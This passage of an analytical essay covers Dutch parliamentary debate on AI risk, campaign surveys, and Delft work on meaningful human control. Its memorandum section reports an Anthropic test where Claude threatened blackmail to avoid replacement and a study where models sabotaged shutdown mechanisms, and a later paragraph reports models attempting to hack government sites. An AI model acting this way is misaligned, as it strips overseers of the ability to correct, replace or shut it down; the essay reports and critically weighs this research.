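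On 29 September 2025, a month before the election, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra introduced a motion that dropped the study and asked for the council itself (*Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra*, 2025). They argued that the government had a "blind spot" for AI and that independent experts could point out new trends, opportunities and risks more quickly. The council would give advice without a minister having to ask for it, which might have made it more willing than other advisers to discuss a loss of control.

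By June 2026 there was still no council. Dassen put "(finally)" in the title of his own proposal for one and cited Kathmann and Six Dijkstra's motion as proof of broad support. He also asked the cabinet to set up a separate AI council of ministers. State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts refused this on 30 June because a ministerial taskforce on future prosperity already covered AI. Aerdts (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI*, added that the cabinet was still working out how best to secure technical knowledge of AI within government. Adriaansens had made a similar argument about existing structures in 2023.

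A taskforce on prosperity will naturally treat AI first as a question of growth, unlike the independent council the members had in mind. This makes the cabinet's claim of overlap less convincing for the experts than for the ministers.

### Dassen's memorandum

An initiative memorandum (*initiatiefnota*) lets a member put proposals to the House without drafting a law. Dassen published his on 18 June 2026 and formally submitted it a week later with a covering letter, *Geleidende brief* (Dassen, 2026). The memorandum contains seventeen proposals and is the longest treatment of advanced AI that a Dutch party leader has put before parliament.

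*Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie* opens with a scene from an experiment by Anthropic in which its model Claude had the task of organising a mailbox. Claude found emails about a chief executive's affair and about a plan to replace Claude with another system. It then threatened to tell the executive's wife about the affair if he switched it off. Dassen asks what would happen if people one day tried to switch off an AI that ran the electricity grid, the financial markets or the country's defence.

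He mentions that the test took place in a secure environment, but not that the researchers had invented the company and deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The experiment shows that a model can choose blackmail under pressure, but doesn't measure how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

Dassen's second piece of evidence is about an emergency stop. In a 2025 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish, eight of thirteen tested models sabotaged the mechanism meant to shut them down at least once, and some did so far more often than others. Dassen says the models wanted to guarantee their own survival, but they were in the middle of simple tasks and may have been trying to finish them.

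Dassen's example suggests that this difference may not matter much in practice. He imagines an AI that counts the potatoes in a factory and resists being switched off only because that would stop it counting. This is a better introduction to the problem than the blackmail story because it doesn't require the machine to have anything like human feelings.

The memorandum is less reliable on why people can't see what goes on inside a model. Dassen partly blames recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next AI, but neural networks were already hard to understand when people built them without AI's help. Mistakes like this could make the memorandum easier for a minister to dismiss.

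Dassen spends more pages on the concentrated power of AI companies than on their technology. He writes that the technology is not necessarily the enemy, and blames the small group of men who own it. He includes a table of their quotations and warns that Dutch companies and public services depend on them. He also discusses jobs, elections, violence against women and the water that data centres use. He combines these issues with the risk of extinction, as did a petition that the digital rights groups refused to sign in 2023.

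### Counting motions

Dassen wanted to prove that the House was neglecting AI, so he counted its motions up to 15 May 2026:

| Type of motion | Number | Of which |
|---|---|---|
| On the opportunities of AI | 40 | 7 asked for less regulation |
| Voicing concern about AI | 29 | 8 asked for regulation |

He found 916 motions on asylum over the same period. He also found that the Jetten cabinet's coalition agreement mentions artificial intelligence twice and asylum 31 times.

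These numbers support his main point, but they don't fully match his yearly average. He dates the first AI motion to 2022 and counts three that year. The other 66 came over about 40 months, or roughly 20 a year, but he gives an average of around 25. Some motions may fit neither category.

The starting date also depends on what counts as AI. In 2019 a committee was already asking questions about an earlier initiative memorandum, on human control over algorithms, and VVD members discussed artificial intelligence in their questions, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). A search for motions containing the words "artificial intelligence" would miss much of what the House did about algorithms after the childcare benefits scandal.

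The comparison with asylum reflects what members argue about more than what they consider important. Asylum divides the parties and has brought down a cabinet, so motions on it embarrass opponents, whereas the two AI motions that passed in April 2023 had almost every party's support. Only 8 of the 69 motions asked the government to regulate AI, which is more telling because it shows that even worried members usually asked for something milder.

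### A treaty and a European frontier model

Dassen's most ambitious proposal is a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. He wants the Netherlands to start with a coalition of medium-sized countries that would agree on what companies may develop, then try to bring in the United States and China. If a company broke the agreement, members would bar the forbidden technology from their markets. Without worldwide rules, he argues, developers will move to the country with the weakest ones, and there will remain too large a risk of "permanent damage" to humanity, a phrase close to the definition of an existential risk.

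He proposes checking whether countries keep their promises through registers of advanced chips, sensors at data centres and security features inside the chips. He wants the government to begin a research programme on verification with ASML, and estimates the potential market at several hundred billion euros. Presenting verification as a business opportunity was sensible, since the cabinet already treated AI as a matter of prosperity.

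The memorandum does not go as far as PauseAI's demand. Dassen writes that governments should hold back AI development when policy cannot keep up with research, and he mentions with approval US senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on new data centres. But he would leave alone specialised systems, such as those used in cancer research, and apply the strictest rules to general models that could replace workers or disable public services.

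Dassen also wants Europe to build more AI. Two days before the memorandum was published, Klos and Dassen (2026), in *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*, asked the government to take the lead with European partners in creating the conditions for leading frontier models, including computing power, research and talent. This seems at odds with the treaty, because Dassen trusts medium-sized countries to begin the negotiations on the grounds that they are not in the race, and his motion would help them join it.

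If Europe had its own models, it might have more influence over the rules, and its governments would have more people able to inspect models built elsewhere. Dassen might have seen less need for European models a week earlier, before the American government banned Anthropic on 12 June from exporting its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban gave European politicians an example of the dependence their advisers had been describing. But the companies racing each other also say they need to be at the frontier to make it safe, and Dassen doesn't explain why a European competitor would slow down when they do not.

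His other proposals include a tax on companies that replace employees with AI, compulsory insurance for AI companies, and prosecution of executives who knowingly ignore safety rules. Compulsory insurance might improve safety, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the company. It works best for accidents that happen often enough for insurers to estimate the risk. Insurers could not cover the loss of control of a superintelligence, because they would not survive it and nobody has the data to set a premium.

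### The cabinet's answers

Aerdts responded to several of these ideas on 30 June, after Dassen raised them in a committee debate on innovation. She thought the American export ban had little direct effect on Dutch competitiveness, because Anthropic had also closed the two models to American users and good alternatives remained available. But she accepted that models such as Mythos threatened Dutch cybersecurity, and thought someone would probably use such a model against the Netherlands eventually.

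She turned down an emergency European summit on AI because EU governments already discussed the subject regularly and three AI events would take place in the autumn. In the same answer she said the cabinet was carrying out a motion by Klos, Dassen and two other members to strengthen Europe's strategic autonomy in AI. The cabinet had thus taken up the request for more European AI, which matched what it was already doing, within two weeks. Its strategy on disruptive autonomous systems took more than a year and a half.

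Dassen tried again on 2 July. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*, Dassen (2026) stated that the cabinet had misread the developments in AI and asked it to press António Costa, the president of the European Council, for an extra summit devoted entirely to AI. In a second amended motion that day, he requested a study of an AI tax that could pay for retraining. He had wanted the tax itself in the memorandum, so he had already lowered his demand to one that more parties could accept. The House prints motions before it votes on them, so the printed texts do not show how the votes went.

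The cabinet formally replied to the memorandum on 25 September, in a letter published by 1848.nl as *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026). It thanked Dassen for raising an important subject and agreed that the effects of AI on the economy and society would keep growing. It wanted to use the opportunities while keeping control over the consequences, a position similar to that of the 2022 and 2024 cabinets. Dassen had argued that it was a mistake to treat AI this way, as one more promising innovation with some risks.

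### Other parties take up the subject

Like Volt, the CDA raised the issue in 2026. In February its member Zwinkels sent questions about a fast-growing autonomous AI assistant that the newspaper NRC had called a "disaster waiting to happen". The dates in *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Zwinkels and Aerdts, 2026) show that the answers took almost twelve weeks.

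On 10 September, Chris Stoffer asked Aerdts what she thought of warnings by researchers at leading AI companies (Stoffer, 2026, *De veiligheidsrisico's van geavanceerde kunstmatige intelligentie*). One had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Another Anthropic employee had said that AI might exterminate humanity. Stoffer leads the SGP, an orthodox Protestant party that has little else in common with Volt. He did not cite the Dutch campaigners.

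GroenLinks-PvdA has concentrated on AI's effect on work. According to a Tweede Kamer transcript, Kathmann told the House that something would be badly wrong if many people's first encounter with AI was losing their job. She wanted the government to consult employers and employees, and to protect job security and workers' say over how companies use AI.

Six days after Stoffer's questions, Dassen interrupted other party leaders during the general debate on the budget to ask for their support. Most joked about Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who uses AI to write social media posts, but CDA leader Henri Bontenbal took Dassen seriously. According to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026), Bontenbal doubted whether the budget debate was the right occasion but promised to support a separate debate on AI. He also backed Dassen's proposal for an AI safety institute,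 possibly with Germany and France.

This may be the most useful support Dassen received all year. The CDA is in the cabinet, and a government can set up an institute without waiting for the United States or China. An institute would also give the Netherlands the kind of public inspectors that the Observatory's treaty depends on. But a party leader's agreement in a debate does not commit ministers to funding one.

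Ten days later, EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had tried to break into American government websites without instructions from their developers. Dassen told the programme that AI belonged at the top of the political agenda and that he still saw too little urgency in the cabinet.

The next clear majority came in late October, when the House supported a motion by Volt and the CDA to ban primary school pupils from using generative AI. The motion passed by a wide margin, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer wil generatieve AI verbieden voor basisschoolleerlingen* (2026). It is the firmest restriction on AI in any of these motions, and it applies to Dutch classrooms, where ministers can act and voters can easily picture the problem.

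Dassen returned to autonomous systems on 9 November, during the debate on the economics ministry's budget. In *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid*, Dassen (2026) stated that AI models increasingly make autonomous decisions without permission, and asked for a legal framework to settle who is liable for the resulting damage. Dassen presented it as an established fact that AI can act on its own, whereas Van Weerdenburg had warned the House in 2023 against talking that way. Clear liability would help the victims of a hacking agent and might make developers more careful, but it would do much less against a catastrophe that left nobody able to sue.

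## What surveys and comparisons show about the campaigns' effect

The Existential Risk Observatory wants more people to be aware of the extinction risk from AI, and has measured this awareness since December 2022, mostly among Americans.

### Three causes of human extinction

The Observatory asks people to name the three events they think could cause human extinction in the next 100 years, with the most likely first. The question does not mention AI, so it does not prompt that answer. The Observatory counts anyone who mentions AI, "robots" or "computers" as aware of the risk, but "technology" does not count. Otto Barten reports that each survey had about 300 respondents, all adults living in the United States. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

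The margin of error for a survey like this is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who mentioned AI and n is the number of respondents. For 24% of 300 people, this gives 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300), or 4.8 percentage points. The margin for a change between two surveys is larger, because both results are uncertain. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins.

| Survey | Mentioned AI | Margin | Rise since previous survey | Margin for the rise |
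|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 5 points | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 3 points | ±5.5 |
| Latest | 24% | ±4.8 | 9 points | ±6.3 |

The first rise, from 7% to 12%, is only just larger than its margin of error. The rise from 12% to 15% is smaller than its margin, so awareness may not have changed in the year after April 2023. The Observatory would have needed about 1,000 people in each survey to detect a rise that small. The rise from 15% to 24% is too large to be plausibly due to sampling error.

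These margins are valid only for a random sample of Americans, which Prolific does not provide. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the Observatory's research, warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The trend can still be right if the same kind of people answered each time, but the level is less certain, so the headline *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* overstates the result. Barten calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own, partly because some respondents gave careless or contradictory answers.

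Readers also objected that the top-three rule would count somebody as unaware if they worry about AI but think nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely to kill everyone. Barten replied that hardly anyone has three other serious extinction worries. But the question asks for three events, so people will usually name three whether they worry about them or not. The survey therefore probably misses some people who know about the risk.

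### The Georgiadis study

The Observatory also tested whether articles and videos change people's minds. Otto Barten (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a study by his colleague Alexia Georgiadis with 500 American and Dutch participants, again from Prolific. They answered the same questions before and after reading or watching one item. Each of the ten items had its own group of 50.

Three of the items were videos: one of Elon Musk's warnings, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears about AI. The other seven were articles from CNBC, Salon, Vox, the Washington Post and the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw. The AD article was about a former Google executive who warned of AI's dangers, and one of the two Trouw articles called for more ambition in The Hague's digital policy.

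On average, 40% of participants named AI for the first time or ranked it higher afterwards, with a range of 26% to 64% across items. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

The 13.5% is odd, because only about 7% of the Americans in that round had named AI unprompted. Barten later explained that many people give a number when asked for one, even if they had not seen AI as an extinction risk. Campaigners should therefore be careful with polls that ask for a probability, since the question can create some of the concern.

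Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles. This difference may partly reflect nationality, because all three Dutch items were articles. The estimate rose by 4.3 points more among women than among men, and by 3 points more among people with a bachelor's degree than among those with other levels of education. Participants who had become more aware of the risk widely supported a government role in regulating AI, but support for military involvement did not rise.

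### Newer articles and a pause

The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven newer items and 350 Americans. According to *AI X-risk in the News*, The Economist's item made 52% of its group more aware. The figure was 48% for items from CNBC and CNN and for an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in TIME, and around 30% for two items from Fox News. The study suggests that trust explains the difference, since more than 80% of participants trusted the first four sources to some degree and fewer trusted Fox. But with 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points, which is too wide to rank The Economist above CNN. Seven items are also too few to separate the effect of trust from that of length, style or choice of speaker.

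The items tested included Barten's first TIME article, written with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It raised the average estimate of extinction by about 4 points, which put it at the bottom with the Fox article. Yudkowsky's article, which demanded a worldwide shutdown of AI development, raised it by 11. The Observatory deserves credit for publishing such a poor result for its director's work. However, the study contains an error in the Observatory's favour. It describes the increase in awareness from 6.9% to 12.3% as growth of 178%, when the correct figure is 78%.

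Participants also said whether AI laboratories should stop training systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium and Government Intervention* gives the averages:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause: yes | 24% | 39% |
| Laboratories should pause: yes or maybe | 61% | 73% |
| Government should impose a pause if they don't: yes | 22% | 35% |
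| Government should impose a pause if they don't: yes or maybe | 56% | 69% |

The majority that the study describes as wanting or considering a pause includes everyone who answered "maybe". Only a minority said yes, even after reading or watching the item. Support was highest, at 54%, in the groups that saw CNN's interview with Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must stop and CNBC's item on why AI needs a six-month pause. These participants had just heard an expert argue for the policy in the question, so some of them could be expected to move towards it.

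Other polls find much more support. In the summer of 2025, 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Americans may have become more worried in the two years between the surveys. But Verasight's question also mentioned that some experts had proposed a pause, and that it would last until stronger regulations were in place. Many people who would hesitate over an unexplained halt could accept a pause on those terms.

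### What the experiments leave out

Neither experiment had a control group, which would have answered the same questions twice but read something unrelated to AI in between, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the article. Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, or reconsidered a question they had answered minutes earlier. People who have just read about AI wiping out humanity also have an obvious answer when asked to name a cause of extinction. This makes it more surprising that about 60% of Georgiadis's participants did not move AI up their lists, though a few may already have had it at the top.

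The Observatory also did not survey participants again weeks later. Barten's summary mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. If about half lasted here too, the average estimate would settle at around 17%. A representative sample would also include people who never volunteer for surveys and would not choose to watch a six-minute video about AI, who are the people a newspaper campaign has most trouble reaching.

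*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of a master's dissertation at Oxford, describes a later and larger experiment in which 1,200 Americans read messages with different emotional appeals. Fear and a credible message did most to raise their sense of risk. But convincing them that regulation could work seemed to matter even more than fear in winning their support for it. This supports the Observatory's move from warnings to a detailed treaty.

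Barten asked the dissertation's author whether something other than emotion could explain the results, since only one article represented each emotion. Studies by Barten's own organisation have the same weakness. CNN's report on Hawking did especially well in the Georgiadis study, and one commenter credited Hawking's reputation. Another noted that most of the clip is an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat, who speaks very well.

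### Who caused the rise in awareness?

Even a perfect experiment would show only how an article affects people who see it. Most Americans never read the Observatory's articles, so it could not show that those articles caused the national rise. By April 2023, at least 80% of participants in every group knew of ChatGPT, and the Observatory's own study lists the media coverage of it as a likely cause. The open letter calling for a pause had come out only weeks before. Since then, Americans have heard warnings from much better-known people, including Hinton and the heads of the AI companies.

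Worry has also grown in countries where the Dutch groups have done little. In Australia, the share of people who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). The tiny Australian campaign that advertised PauseAI's first protests is unlikely to have caused this rise.

The Observatory could isolate its own effect by publishing in some regional newspapers but not others, and surveying readers of both groups of papers before publication and some months after. This would be feasible in a country the size of the Netherlands, but expensive for a small foundation.

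Barten has made larger claims. In a comment on an online forum, he listed about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers, a sold-out debate and "a passed parliamentary motion" as results of the Observatory's work. The articles and the debate certainly were, but he did not explain how the Observatory had brought about the motion.

It is also unclear how much awareness achieves. One reader of the latest survey told Barten that if a quarter of Americans put AI among their top three extinction risks, his goal was nearly accomplished. Barten disagreed because he still thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction was unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) supports his caution. Of 3,008 registered American voters polled in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their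 two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher.

This is a problem for the Observatory's theory of change, and it fits the claim in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation.

### What Dutch people think

The Observatory's later surveys did not include Dutch respondents, so they cannot show whether opinion changed in the country where it did most of its early work. Other pollsters have asked Dutch people about AI, but rarely about human extinction.

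The closest question comes from KPMG's *AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025), a survey the consultancy ran with the pollster Ipsos I&O in October. Of 1,013 respondents, 33% thought people would always keep enough control over AI systems and 35% disagreed. 83% wanted the law to ensure human control, and only 13% thought existing laws protected people well enough. These results suggest support for regulation, but they are weaker evidence of worry about an AI takeover, because respondents could have been thinking of AI used in a benefits system or a job application.

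The same people were fairly positive about AI overall. On a five-point scale, 41% leaned towards seeing opportunities and 29% towards seeing threats, including 8% who saw mainly threats. These figures may overstate how positive the Dutch are about AI, because KPMG left out the 11% who did not know the term, who were mostly older or less educated.

People who have used AI seem to be more optimistic about it. In a May 2023 survey, Ipsos (2023) found that 44% of people who had used AI software saw mainly opportunities, compared with 14% of those who had not. People who already like the technology are more likely to try it, so this doesn't prove that using it reassures them. But two thirds of KPMG's respondents were using AI by late 2025, and a campaign has to persuade them that the technology behind a tool they find useful could kill them.

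Jobs and disinformation rank high among the specific worries about AI that people report in surveys. Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026) reports that 75% of adults surveyed in 2025 expected AI to eliminate certain jobs and 64% expected it to reduce workers' knowledge and skills. An earlier survey, reported in Waag Futurelab's *Dutch population sets priorities for AI research agenda*, asked 1,327 people to judge twelve themes that a citizen panel had helped to choose. Fake news and polarisation ranked highest, with 58% calling the subject crucial, and power relations and privacy were also prominent. Meindertsma had therefore picked themes that mattered to the public when he rewrote the 2023 petition around disinformation and privacy.

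*Tussen hoop en vrees* (Houtkamp, Sie Dhian Ho and colleagues, 2026) is more useful for judging priorities because it compares AI with other dangers. In December 2025, 4,119 people rated how badly 54 international developments would affect Dutch security and prosperity. Disruption by new technologies such as AI ranked 46th for impact, with an average of 6.39 out of 10, although 67.7% thought it likely within five years. Multiplying impact by likelihood moves it to 33rd. The growing power of large technology companies ranked tenth for impact and second on the combined score.

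The question was about disruption of society and the economy, so people who fear extinction had no obvious way to say so. Still, the ranking suggests that a Dutch politician who wants to talk about AI will find more voters by starting with the companies, as Dassen's memorandum does.

### Is Dutch advocacy unusually visible?

Britain is the best country for comparison because it has an active campaign aimed directly at parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prevent extinction by superintelligence, briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in just over a year, according to its *2025 Impact report*. More than 110 British lawmakers joined its coalition, which recognises superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI also takes credit for two House of Lords debates and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament.

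Britain has nearly four times as many people as the Netherlands, and its parliament has roughly 1,450 members across both houses, compared with 225 in the Dutch parliament. The same share of Dutch lawmakers would be about 17. Perhaps ten members of the House of Representatives have led on advanced AI since 2023, and most of them spoke about research, jobs or autonomous systems rather than superintelligence. By this measure, Dutch advocacy is less successful than British advocacy, even allowing for size.

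ControlAI's successes are self-reported, and joining a coalition commits a lawmaker to very little. A Dutch motion at least needs a majority of votes, and the one on AI safety research passed well over a year before ControlAI's campaign got going. The British campaigners have since gone further than the Dutch, and they did so while telling lawmakers about extinction "without mincing words". This casts doubt on the assumption behind the softened Dutch petition that politicians and public figures need a milder message.

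Protest turnout shows a similar result. PauseAI's Amsterdam protest in December 2025 drew 1.4 people per million inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the London march two months later drew more than 4 per million in the UK. But London's protest in May 2024 was smaller per head than Amsterdam's. Turnouts this small depend heavily on who organises the protest and whom they invite.

The Netherlands does stand out for its organisations. Few countries of 18 million people have produced both an international protest movement on AI and a foundation that holds events around AI summits. Much of their activity took place abroad, where campaigners could reach the governments and companies that matter most to them, so part of what Dutch campaigners started counts as British in a comparison by country.

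## Designing for values and human control: philosophy in Delft and Eindhoven

Dutch philosophers were working on how to keep people in charge of machines well before anyone in the country campaigned about superintelligence. Many worked at technical universities and wanted to produce something the engineers there could use.

### From value-sensitive design to Design for Values

The American researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed value-sensitive design in the 1990s, starting from the idea that every technology favours some values over others, whether or not its designers notice. The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* counts everyone affected by a technology as a stakeholder, including people who never use it. Friedman's method combines conceptual work on what a value means, empirical work on the people involved, and technical work on the product. In a project on web browsers,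 for example, her team worked out what informed consent to cookies would require, compared this with what browsers did, and built a tool that showed people what websites were storing.

Jeroen van den Hoven and Ibo van de Poel, philosophers at TU Delft, developed a version of this approach that is closer to engineering, often called Design for Values. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that ethics should influence a technology while designers can still change it, and should eventually be translated into requirements they can design for. For example, a programmer can't implement "respect privacy" until someone specifies what the program must and must not do.

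In 2013 Van de Poel proposed a method for this called the value hierarchy, in which designers translate each value into norms and each norm into design requirements. Delft Design for Values (2018) mentions his example of housing for chickens. Animal welfare is the value, a norm might be that hens need somewhere to perch, and a requirement would set a minimum length of perch per hen. Each norm has to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together have to be sufficient, so perches alone would not be enough if the hens could not turn around.

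### A hierarchy for a hiring system

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI system that could use such a hierarchy. Job applicants record video answers to an employer's questions. The system scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity. It learned to do this from interviews with current employees and their annual evaluations. Applicants who score above a threshold go through to the next round. Nobody sees an explanation of the scores, and applicants don't see their own score.

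The employer hopes to reduce discrimination, while applicants may care about controlling how they present themselves. A hierarchy for these two values might look like this:

| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Equally suitable applicants have an equal chance, whatever their ethnicity | Pass rates for equally suitable applicants differ by at most 5 percentage points between ethnic groups |
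| Non-discrimination | Only qualities relevant to the job count | The system ignores faces and tone of voice |
| Control over self-presentation | Applicants decide what to reveal about themselves | The system does not ask for or infer ethnicity |
| Control over self-presentation | Applicants can correct a wrong impression | Rejected applicants see the reasons and can ask for a human interview |

The requirements in the first and third rows conflict. The employer cannot compare pass rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. Amsterdam had a similar problem with its welfare model, because it still had to test for bias against non-Dutch applicants after leaving nationality out of the model.

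Van de Poel prefers to resolve value conflicts through better design. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* recounts his example of the Oosterschelde, a sea inlet in Zeeland. A closed dam would have protected the land but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem, so engineers built a barrier that closes only in severe weather. The employer could likewise ask applicants to fill in a separate, voluntary questionnaire for an outside auditor, and keep the answers from everyone involved in hiring.

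This eases the conflict but does not remove it. Suppose 400 people apply, 40 of them belong to one minority, and half of those 40 answer the questionnaire. Even if all 20 were equally suitable, a pass rate of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, far too large to check a 5-point limit. The employer could make the questionnaire compulsory, wait years for more data or accept a weaker test. The hierarchy does not show which option is right, but it does show what the employer is giving up, and rejected applicants could at least dispute that trade-off.

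### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats used it before anybody had a precise theory of it. Having a person present is not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the decision without controlling it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven looked for a better definition in the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia may see a good reason to go outside but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. The Delft philosophers treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and set two conditions for it.

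The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. This must hold in situations that could have occurred as well as in those that did. For example, the system should detect children if they are near a target, not report them if they are absent, and adjust its actions accordingly.

An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies fails this condition. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A farmer who used it to keep wolves away from sheep would have a system that responded to snow rather than wolves. A self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists can still meet the condition if it obeys the traffic rules and runs only on lanes that cyclists cannot enter, so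 designers can change the road instead of the car.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. A pilot with an automatic collision-avoidance system can meet this condition by checking the equipment before the flight and knowing when to override it, even though the system acts faster than the pilot in an emergency.

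The condition fails if the two kinds of understanding belong to different people. For example, nobody is in a position to prevent an accident if the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training.

A system can meet both conditions and still cause serious harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for military advantage. The weapon is under meaningful human control, and the commander is guilty of an unlawful attack. The definition also leaves open whose reasons count, which is often what people disagree about. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to resolve another problem, an ambiguity in how philosophers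 had formulated the idea.

### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing are still rather abstract for someone building a product. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group that included engineers, designers and van den Hoven himself, proposed four more practical properties:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it can work and where it ought to. A hammer can injure someone, but it is for nails. The hiring system might rank applicants for office jobs but never decide whom to dismiss.
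2. People and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. The employer, the applicants and the system should mean roughly the same thing by "teamwork". In a car, the driver and the software must not each believe that the other is steering.
3. People have enough ability and authority to match their responsibility. Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over something they are unable to do. A manager who merely signs the system's recommendations has authority on paper, but may no longer be able to judge applicants independently.
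4. Every action of the AI has a link to human decisions. People know they are responsible when they make a choice about the system, and an investigator can later find the choices that led to a particular outcome.

The third property would have helped the caseworkers in the childcare benefits scandal, who could not see the reasons for a risk score. The fourth is the easiest to check, because it only requires finding out whether a company has the records. The first is much harder to check. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that its boundaries will remain blurred, since people disagree about morals and many moral considerations cannot be measured. They conclude that people, not the AI, should decide when a system may cross those boundaries, and sometimes the right decision will be not to use AI at all.

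### Autonomous weapons and the 2023 summit in The Hague

Critics of autonomous weapons make three main objections. They argue that machines cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge whether an attack is proportionate. They also argue that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong, however well it decides, and that there may be nobody to hold responsible after a war crime. A requirement of meaningful human control appeals to people with any of these worries, which helps to explain its success. Denmark, for example, said that all use of force must remain under such control, and by November 2015 nine countries had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

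The phrase also obscured a disagreement about when a person has to decide. Some scholars, including Peter Asaro, wanted a human to approve each attack shortly before it happened. Mark Roorda thought commanders could keep control by following NATO's procedures for choosing targets, even if nobody was involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that people can exercise control earlier and from a distance. But they doubted that existing procedures were enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its software security, the chance of civilians being nearby and whether staff could switch it off in time. They thought the weapons of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in a changing environment, though future ones might be.

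The Dutch government hosted the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM) with South Korea in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding call to action on responsible military use of AI, which did not ban any weapon. "Responsible use" is easier for governments to accept than meaningful human control, because they can promise it without saying which person must understand the weapon, or when.

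The summit still got the United States and China to support the same text on AI, as the campaigners' treaty would require. It did so three months before PauseAI was founded, with a demand weak enough for both countries to accept. The Dutch government could draw on a philosophical tradition at home, but the modest result suggests that diplomacy mattered more than precise definitions.

### Roel Dobbe and system safety

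Roel Dobbe, the Delft computer scientist who thinks talk of superintelligence suits technology companies, approaches the control of AI by studying accidents. Researchers in his field, system safety, have decades of experience with software in dangerous settings such as aviation. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from the American engineer Nancy Leveson to AI.

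Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system can be extremely accurate and still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Safety depends on how software, people, rules and surroundings work together, so testing the software alone cannot establish it.

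Engineers in this field first identify hazards, states that could lead to an accident in the worst conditions, and then look for constraints that keep the system out of them. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla pointed out that neither the driver nor the car had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. American investigators also blamed the design, which let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and could not identify crossing traffic. Better cameras would be one remedy, and blocking Autopilot on roads where trucks can cross would be another.

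Leveson's method also requires a controller, human or automatic, to have a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act, a way to observe the results, and an adequate model of what it controls. Dobbe applied these four conditions to the childcare benefits scandal. The risk model influenced decisions using illegitimate data, had no safeguards, and did not account for how a false accusation would affect a family.

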